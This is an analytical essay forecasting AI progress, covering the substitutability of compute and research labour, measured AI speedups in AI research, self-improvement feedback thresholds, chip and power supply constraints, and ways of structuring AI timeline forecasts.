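A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into a single amount of research effort. θ is a constant, φ sets whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, and λ allows for the waste when many people work in parallel. The combining formula is

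F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Suppose compute stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and AI systems add a lot of research labour. Research effort then grows as follows.

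| Labour | Substitutes (σ = 2) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 1,000 times as much | 266× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2× |

If researchers and chips are substitutes, researchers who are short of chips can compensate by thinking harder and designing better tests. If they are complements, untested ideas accumulate when chips are short, and hiring more researchers soon achieves nothing.

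Even if compute and labour are complements, software progress could still accelerate dramatically before a shortage of chips stops the acceleration. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a milder case with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. In that case, unlimited labour would speed up software progress about 30 times, so ten years of progress would take four months.

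### Two answers from the same firms

For a long time nobody had measured σ for AI research. Epoch AI said as much in a passage that Forethought quotes, and it fell back on evidence from other parts of the economy, including manufacturing plants. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

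ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies increased their compute per employee by more than the change in relative prices. This gave σ = 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the model they hope to improve, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, calculated as K divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

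The same purchases can support both answers. In a hypothetical company, wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, the newest model needs four times as much compute as the last, and research compute per employee triples. Labour has become twice as expensive relative to compute, and the company uses three times as much compute per employee, so σ is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs twice as much, and the company can run a quarter fewer of them per employee. If research compute is measured in these experiments, σ is ln 0.75 / ln 0.5, or about 0.4.

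The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. The right input is the raw amount of compute if tests of a fixed size stay reliable as models grow, but the number of frontier-sized experiments if tests have to grow with the models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some support to the second view. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Whitfill and Wu also note that accounting for training compute completely changed the result of the raw-compute version, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

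The data are too weak to settle the question. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the error wouldn't affect σ, which depends only on changes. But a constant ratio assumes that no company ever ran more or fewer frontier-sized experiments. All the variation in experiments per employee then comes from headcount, which includes sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

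The raw-compute estimate is also less certain than it looks. The two researchers say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies that researchers and compute are complements. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out 1. Both researchers later joined the team behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. As a cheap next step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

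### Getting more out of each experiment

A shortage of chips matters less if better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which Forethought says they have done in the past. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on a model of a given ability, so neither holds the other back. This works only while developers keep studying models of that ability. If they use every gain to build a more capable model, a frontier-sized experiment takes as large a share of their chips as before.

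*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways around the problem, such as predicting large-scale results more accurately from small tests, or moving to approaches that need less compute. AI systems that are very good at research might do both well. Past hiring can't show how much they would help, because companies have never been able to hire a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than a human.

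The same paper warns against overestimating how much progress extra research effort brings. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3×. Because both have grown together, it's easy to credit researchers with progress that came from the chips, especially as some inventions work best in large training runs. A forecaster who made this mistake would expect too much progress in a future where AI labour multiplied but the stock of chips did not grow with it.

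### Laboratories short of chips

A better test would be a change in chip supply that had nothing to do with research. American export controls look like one. Since 2022 they have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still hire plenty of researchers. If new algorithms depend heavily on computing power for experiments, Chinese developers should have fallen further and further behind.

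In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese developers of open-weight models were only about four months behind. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows 4.5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 13.5× a year, or about 2.4× every four months. A developer with a fifth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be more than seven months behind. To be only four months behind, it would need methods about twice as efficient, and one might conclude that a shortage of chips had made it more inventive.

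That conclusion doesn't follow, because the laboratories learn from one another. Through distillation, a developer can benefit from the leader's compute without owning the chips. It can also read papers, study other companies' open models and hire people who know what worked. A laboratory that copied everything four months late would advance as fast as the leader, even if it could discover nothing by itself. A steady lag could therefore mean that chips are nearly useless for research, or that they are essential and the leader's discoveries spread quickly.

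Ideas also spread in the other direction, since Chinese companies publish much of their work. And outsiders don't know how many chips each company has, including stockpiles and machines rented abroad. Better evidence would come from tracing where new methods first appeared and how many chips their inventors had, or from checking whether the lag grew after the leaders stopped publishing and blocked others from training on their models.

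A chip shortage can also change which algorithms people look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they were planning huge runs. If compute stopped growing for a long time, developers might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. DeepSeek's engineers similarly wrote their own communication software to make up for the slow links between the export-compliant chips used to train its V3 model. If this is common, a lasting chip shortage would slow progress in algorithms less than past trends imply.

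### AI assistance in the laboratory

The most detailed figures on AI assistance come from Anthropic, which builds and sells the models it measures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

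Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. METR tested AI models on a problem with less room for improvement, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% speedup had taken about $2,500 of human work, according to The Decoder. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve a record from March 2026. The models found some savings cheaply, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars. Both results would make sense if AI systems are very good at finding easy savings but much worse at finding those that experts have missed.

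Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Choosing what to try next is harder for AI than carrying out a plan. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

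Large speedups of some tasks can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose that AI does half of a project's work 52 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes

0.5 + 0.5/52 ≈ 0.51

of its former time, so it runs slightly less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met it: after Claude began to write most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. Waiting for experiments to finish is another part of the work that faster coding doesn't shorten.

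Tadepalli builds the same idea into a model of AI research in which tasks are complements. A more efficient AI system does more of the tasks it can already do, but a more capable one also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, making the AI infinitely fast would at most double the pace of the project, while having it help with 90% of the work at the same 52× speedup would make the project about 8.5 times as fast.

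By September 2026, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the arithmetic better than the 52× figure.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could make progress keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, that happens if

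return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds around 6.5 points. The research gain must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. That extra research improves algorithms enough to add another point, and the cycle repeats.

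Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Even if the fourfold gain from the staff poll is correct and all of it came from those 16 points, the gain per point is 4^(1/16), or about 9%. At that rate, each new point would lead to a little more than half of another, then about a third of one, and so on. The team therefore judges that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI assistance would speed up progress, but progress would still depend on growing inputs from outside the loop.

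Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this conclusion. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms comes from the 2024 study of text prediction, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of 10× a year that includes post-training and other improvements. Using 10× and leaving everything else unchanged more than doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% is enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures what people produce, while research effort also includes compute.

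An average over 16 points could also hide a recent strengthening. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that runs AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Does assistance reach every field?

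If AI assistants become a major source of new ideas and working code, progress in training, inference and robot control will share a stronger common cause than when separate groups of people worked on each. Training and inference could also speed each other up. A more capable model can make the software that runs it more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, which can then improve training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The NanoGPT result suggests that the second loop is still weak, because spending more on AI labour soon stopped producing improvements.

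AI assistance helps most where a program can check the result quickly, such as when an engineer wants the same model to produce tokens faster. It helps less with new model designs, because testing one may take a long and expensive training run. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect software can only double the speed. And if training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, eliminating all the compute used by one only halves the total. Progress could therefore come in spurts, with AI quickly improving the parts it is good at and progress then slowing until the other parts improve.

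Robot control will probably benefit later and less evenly. AI can write the training code for a robot controller, build simulations and look for mistakes in recordings, but robots still have to collect new data in real time. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI systems can improve themselves, but it gives no measurements to support this. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up narrow, easily checked work, including AI research, before it improves at most of the work people pay for.

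AI assistance could make progress in different fields more closely correlated. Suppose a field's good and bad years come partly from a source common to all fields and partly from causes of its own. If the common part is typically half as large as the field's own part, the correlation between two fields is 0.2. If AI assistance makes the common part twice as large, the correlation rises to 0.5. Fields would also share disappointments. If AI turned out to be poor at finding new research ideas, training, inference and robot control would all progress more slowly than expected.

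Fields that advance because of a shared resource, such as chips, can also compete for it. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training robot models. During a shortage, inference research might speed up because managers had moved chips to it from robotics. As AI takes over more of the thinking, research in every field will depend more on the supply of chips.

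## Do chip and power production follow AI progress or limit it?

The 2023 comment treated chip and power production as part of a feedback loop, both contributing to AI progress and boosted by it. "Hardware" is too broad a category to test this, because it covers four quantities with different causes: how much computing a dollar buys, how much computing a watt supports, how many chips factories make, and how much electricity reaches data centres.

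### Four growth rates

| Quantity | Growth per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Performance per watt | About 1.4× | AI hardware |
| Chip production | 2.5× | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
| Electricity use | 1.5× | AI-focused data centres in 2025 |
| Training compute | 5× | Frontier language models since 2020 |

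The performance-per-watt figure is from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The electricity figure is from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on energy policy. The other three figures are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Chip production is growing because manufacturers are making both more chips and better ones. If a dollar buys 1.49× as much performance each year, and the total performance sold grows 2.5× a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7× a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for slightly more of the growth than better chips do.

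Manufacturing capacity gives a rough idea of the number of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips and also packages them, joining processors and memory on one piece of silicon. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase.

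Better chips arrive in bursts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on peak calculation speed, but AI agents also depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year by a measure that includes both, while plain calculating capacity grew 2.6×.

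Electricity is the hardest of the four to measure. The best-known estimate, about 30 gigawatts (GW) for AI at the end of 2025, was calculated from chip sales, not measured directly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, servers and networking. If all those chips ran at full power for a year, they would use 263 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is more than half of the IEA's 2025 figure for all data centres, 485 TWh, which includes non-AI use. Some of the chips were probably idle or had no data centre to run in yet, so AI's actual consumption was probably lower.

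Data on the largest sites fit the other rates well. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months (3.3× a year), and the record for power doubles every ten months (2.3× a year). Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that computing per watt grows about 1.4× a year.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as the computing power of new chips. Developers achieve this partly by running each job for longer and giving it a larger share of their chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the computation that one year's new chips can do in a year. If both growth rates continued, the largest run would need all of the new chips' capacity in less than seven years.

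### Who pays for the chips?

The main feedback loop is financial. Useful models attract paying customers, the revenue pays for chips and power, and developers use the extra compute to train better models, test more ideas and serve more customers.

Revenue has grown. The IEA reports that major model providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the growth of Anthropic, the fastest-growing frontier company, at roughly tenfold a year.

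Spending has followed AI progress or run ahead of it. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion. Wall Street's average forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). Computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

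But AI revenue doesn't yet pay for all this. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software, and a growing part comes from investors. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It found that spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

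If these companies could not spend more than their cash flow, their spending could grow by only 23% a year. Performance per dollar is improving 1.49× a year, so the computing power they bought would grow about 1.8× a year, compared with 2.5× for the whole market now. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, from August 2026, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the *immediate* obstacle. The IEA stresses that growth will depend on what investors expect.

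Those expectations make hardware depend on software more than revenue alone would. Investors could cut chip orders after a disappointing generation of models, well before any customer stopped paying, or fund more chips after an impressive one, years before it earned any money.

### AI as a hardware engineer

AI could also improve hardware directly, by helping to design chips, write the programs that run on them, or build factories and power plants. The measured gains so far are mostly in software for existing chips.

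In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program for a chip's basic calculations, by 23%, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That is worth a great deal of money to a company of Google's size, but if its capacity grows 2.5× a year, new chips add that much capacity in about three days.

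DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had arranged 25 blocks of a new Google AI chip with 6.2% less wiring than human experts' layouts. Shorter wires can save power and time, but the 6.2% figure doesn't measure how much better the finished chip is. Other researchers have also disputed earlier comparisons between the method and ordinary design tools.

The evidence on AI in construction and energy is mostly forecasts. The IEA thinks AI could noticeably reduce energy costs in heavy industry, but the energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using AI more. On present evidence, AI has helped chip production far more by attracting investment than by doing engineering. That could change, since a system that designed a much better chip would help every factory at once, though someone would still have to manufacture the chip.

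### What money can't hurry

The construction time for a chip factory comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the one for a data centre comes from Epoch AI. The figure for transmission lines comes from a 2025 IEA report. The other three figures come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's 2026 report.

| What a buyer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |
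| A gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| A chip factory | 3 to 5 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |
| Transmission lines in advanced economies | 4 to 8 years |

High demand doesn't necessarily shorten these waits. In 2021, a chip shortage kept car makers from building about 11 million vehicles and cost them $210 billion in revenue, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older, simpler ones, yet even with that much money on offer, chip makers could not meet the demand in under three years.

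AI companies have run into one shortage after another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, the bottleneck became high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. The three main suppliers have practically sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the machines in them. Both Epoch AI and the IEA expect the memory shortage to last through 2027.

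Processors themselves were easier to get. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding customers who used them for phones and laptops, but almost all the high-bandwidth memory was already going to AI. Epoch AI expects processors to become a more serious constraint as AI uses a larger share of them.

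People disagree more about power. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for electricity too. A rough calculation supports this. An Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and uses 0.7 kilowatts, or 1.75 with Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity costs about $6,100. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by less than a fifth. Counting servers and buildings in the total would make the percentage increase smaller.

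Developers can also generate their own power. Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, making the cuts when demand from other users is highest.

But developers who can afford a gas turbine may still have to wait for one. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a data centre generating its own power from gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects of this kind. So power probably limits how soon a data centre can open more than it limits how much computing the world can eventually afford.

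### The Texas queue

Governments can make data centres wait longer for a grid connection. On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of new data centres and told regulators to stop connecting them to the grid until the audit was complete. Large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). On 21 September, the governor also halted the state environmental permits that data centres need.

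The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects a widely shared story that the freeze was over. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the grid operator, ERCOT, had ended its own pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and state commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

The 474 GW is a poor measure of demand. The head of Texas's utility commission said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed projects totalling 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from its first group study. But even the top tier is more than twice the power Epoch AI estimated for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

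### Following demand until it can't

A long record of hardware growing alongside AI doesn't rule out a limit. In a given year,

chips delivered = the smaller of (chips that buyers will pay for, chips that factories can make).

Suppose that demand grows 2.5× a year, and that factories begin with plenty of spare capacity but can expand by only half each year.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | Delivered | Growth |
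|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 25 | 60 | 25 | 2.5× |
| 3 | 63 | 90 | 63 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 156 | 135 | 135 | 2.2× |
| 5 | 391 | 203 | 203 | 1.5× |

Suppose chip deliveries match demand exactly for three years. A forecaster who saw only those data would conclude that hardware follows AI progress and needs no separate estimate. By the fifth year, buyers get about half the chips they want, and model developers who were counting on the rest have to change their plans. Chips were a complement to AI progress all along, but nobody could tell while they were plentiful. The same would happen if chips stayed plentiful and power ran short.

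Shortages usually show up in prices and waiting times before they show up in quantities. By those measures, hardware was already limiting AI in 2026, since suppliers had sold out of memory and buyers were waiting years for turbines. Growth in new computing power has also slowed, from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Some slowdown after 2023 was likely anyway, because 6× a year was a surge from a small base.

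Capacity also responds to demand, which the table doesn't show. For example, after about a year of shortage, TSMC had built enough packaging capacity to move the bottleneck elsewhere. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make very fast growth in data-centre electricity use less likely in the next few years, but that the investment they attract could allow faster growth after 2030. Its central forecast is 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 2025 figure.

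### Shocks to one side

If hardware and software were a single trend, an event that affected one would quickly affect the other. Several recent and possible events would test this.

Export controls have cut off China's access to chips but not to researchers. When the United States tightened its rules on memory, it closed a large market. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. American chip designers were soon buying nearly all of the world's supply. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

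Some restricted chips still reach China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. Even so, China has a large shortage of chips, yet its models lag by only a few months, so the shortage has had only a weak visible effect on software.

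A war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock, because TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the company's chairman at the time said that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Existing chips elsewhere would keep running, and researchers outside the war zone could keep working. But the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5× a year, so one year without new chips would leave it at only 40% of what it would otherwise have been.

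The Texas freeze is milder. It delays buildings in one state, and companies can send some of the chips elsewhere.

Shocks can also start on the software side. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 because of safety concerns, but chip production continued. Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips it shipped between the second and third quarters. A short pause at one company barely affects factories that have orders for years ahead, but a long pause across the industry would reduce those orders and affect chip supply for years after training resumed.

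### From 100,000 wafers to a billion

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 46% estimate for chips and power by giving equal weight to seven possibilities for how much of both an AGI would need.

| Wafers needed | Gigawatt power plants needed | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
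| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The average of the last column is 46%. The rows come from a calculation for 2038 that always uses the same hypothetical chip, 100 times as cost-effective and energy-efficient as an H100. The calculated need therefore varies only with how much computation it takes to train and run an AGI, which depends on software.

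If software needed a tenth of the computation in every case, each possibility would move up a row and the average would rise from 46% to about 60%. If it needed a hundredth, the average would rise to about 74%. If it needed ten times as much, the average would fall to about 32%.

The link between chips and power matters less. The calculation multiplies the two chances within each row, which treats them as independent, although a boom would probably pay for both. Even if the two were as closely linked as possible, the chance of both could not exceed the smaller figure in each row, and the average would be only about 51%.

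Wafer production for AI has already exceeded one of the requirements in the table. To supply a million wafers, factories would have to make 200,000 a year for five years. The paper estimated that Nvidia was using about 20,000 a year in early 2023, and gave a tenfold increase within 15 years a 90% chance. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, or roughly 400,000. Part of the increase comes from counting four companies instead of one. Still, the industry reached twice the required rate about 13 years before the forecast period ends.

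This barely changes the average, because the paper's estimated chance of success in that case was already high. The 10-million-wafer case matters more. It needs 2 million wafers a year, about 60% of the 2025 supply of advanced wafers for all purposes, and 100 GW of power. Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The paper's 34% chance of success in this case now looks low, though it depends on having enough electricity as well as enough chips.

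The imagined chip also looks attainable. Performance per dollar, improving 1.49× a year, would increase a hundredfold in about 11 and a half years, in 2034 or 2035. Performance per watt, improving 1.4× a year, would take just under 14 years. Both would reach a hundredfold improvement before 2038 if engineers can keep up those rates.

At the other end of the range, more efficient software could make the whole step easy. A current agent probably uses at most 5 × 10^15 operations per second. If a system that could do a person's job needed no more than that, about 150,000 wafers of the imagined chips could do a tenth of the world's work. At the 2025 rate, AI companies would use that many wafers in under five months. But such a system might need far more computation, and developers would also have to train it.

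For the next two or three years, hardware is mainly an input to AI progress rather than a result of it, because factories, turbines and grid connections that nobody has started building won't be ready in time, however good the models become. Over ten or fifteen years, the number of chips depends largely on what AI earns and what investors expect it to earn, so it belongs to the same trend as the software. Chip performance per dollar and per watt is less closely tied to that trend, because it depends on chip engineering, where AI's measured contribution is still small.

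## How should a forecast of advanced AI be divided?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether ten events would all happen. Most other models of AI timelines compare the effective compute that advanced AI would need with the effective compute that developers will have each year. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending all increase the supply, and a large gain in one can make up for a small gain in another. A forecaster using this method adds three gains together instead of multiplying three probabilities.

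### One total or three targets

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose advanced AI requires effective compute to grow by eight orders of magnitude. A forecaster expects that, by the forecast date, algorithms will supply four of them, chips 1.5 and spending 1.5, for a total of seven. (The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.) The forecaster uses a bell curve for the uncertainty about each gain, with a standard deviation, or typical size of a miss, of 1.5 orders of magnitude for algorithms, 0.5 for chips and 1 for spending.

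The forecaster could set three separate targets that add up to eight, such as 4.5 for algorithms and 1.75 each for chips and spending. The chances of reaching them are 37%, 31% and 40%, which multiply to about 4.6%. Alternatively, the forecaster could add the gains. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.87,

and the chance that it exceeds eight is about 30%. In roughly 85% of the cases that reach eight, at least one gain misses its separate target.

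Now suppose the gains tend to be high or low together, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The expected total is still seven, but its standard deviation rises to 2.5.

| Orders of magnitude needed | Chance if independent | Chance if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 66% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 30% | 34% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Correlation makes a very distant target about six times as likely to be reached, but a near one slightly less likely, because when one gain is small, the others tend to be small too. So evidence that several kinds of progress share a cause makes both very early and very late dates more likely, and doesn't always bring the expected date forward. For a target of eight, adding the gains matters far more than correlating them.

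Naming the shared cause helps. Suppose that half of the variation in each gain comes from investors' confidence in AI, which produces the same correlation of 0.5. The chance of reaching eight is then 80% if confidence turns out one standard deviation higher than expected, and 1% if it turns out one standard deviation lower. Two forecasters who disagree only about investors' confidence could therefore give very different answers.

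### How a 2020 forecast held up

Ajeya Cotra added up gains in this way in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. (TAI, or transformative AI, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) She used several comparisons with biology, such as the amount of calculation a human brain performs, to estimate how much compute TAI would require. She then projected algorithmic progress, the price of compute and spending, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

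Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's projections with later data. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later data suggest about 200%, a threefold improvement. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, when it grew 10.7×. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The threefold figure is uncertain too, since it is close to the 2024 estimate from text prediction, but a large part of the error clearly came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

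This kind of check is an advantage of dividing a forecast into measurable rates. Five years later, someone could find the wrong rate, replace it and rerun the calculation. Nobody could do this with a 60% chance of "algorithms for transformative AGI", because no measurement made in the meantime would show that it was too low.

Cotra's best measurement of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, where the compute requirement halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because it might depend on "partially-independent sub-problems" such as vision, language and motor control. Her model uses a single rate of algorithmic progress for all of these, so any lag in motor control has to lower that rate. If language advances quickly and motor control slowly, the rate will be too low for office work and too high for robots.

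Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, criticised the report for giving important rates single values rather than ranges. That makes the total look more certain than it is, as too small a standard deviation would in the invented example. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that researchers who found the current approach too slow would look for another. A model of one approach can only estimate the chance that advanced AI will arrive through that approach.

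Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses ranges for most of these quantities. It estimates the requirement from a scaling law, by asking how much compute a model would need before a human judge could not reliably tell its scientific papers from an expert's. The model counts transformative AI as achievable when

A × I × F > T.

A is the gain from better algorithms, I is spending on the largest training run, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and T is the requirement. Taking logarithms turns the left side into a sum like the one in the example. A computer draws each quantity from its range many times and counts how often the condition holds for each year.

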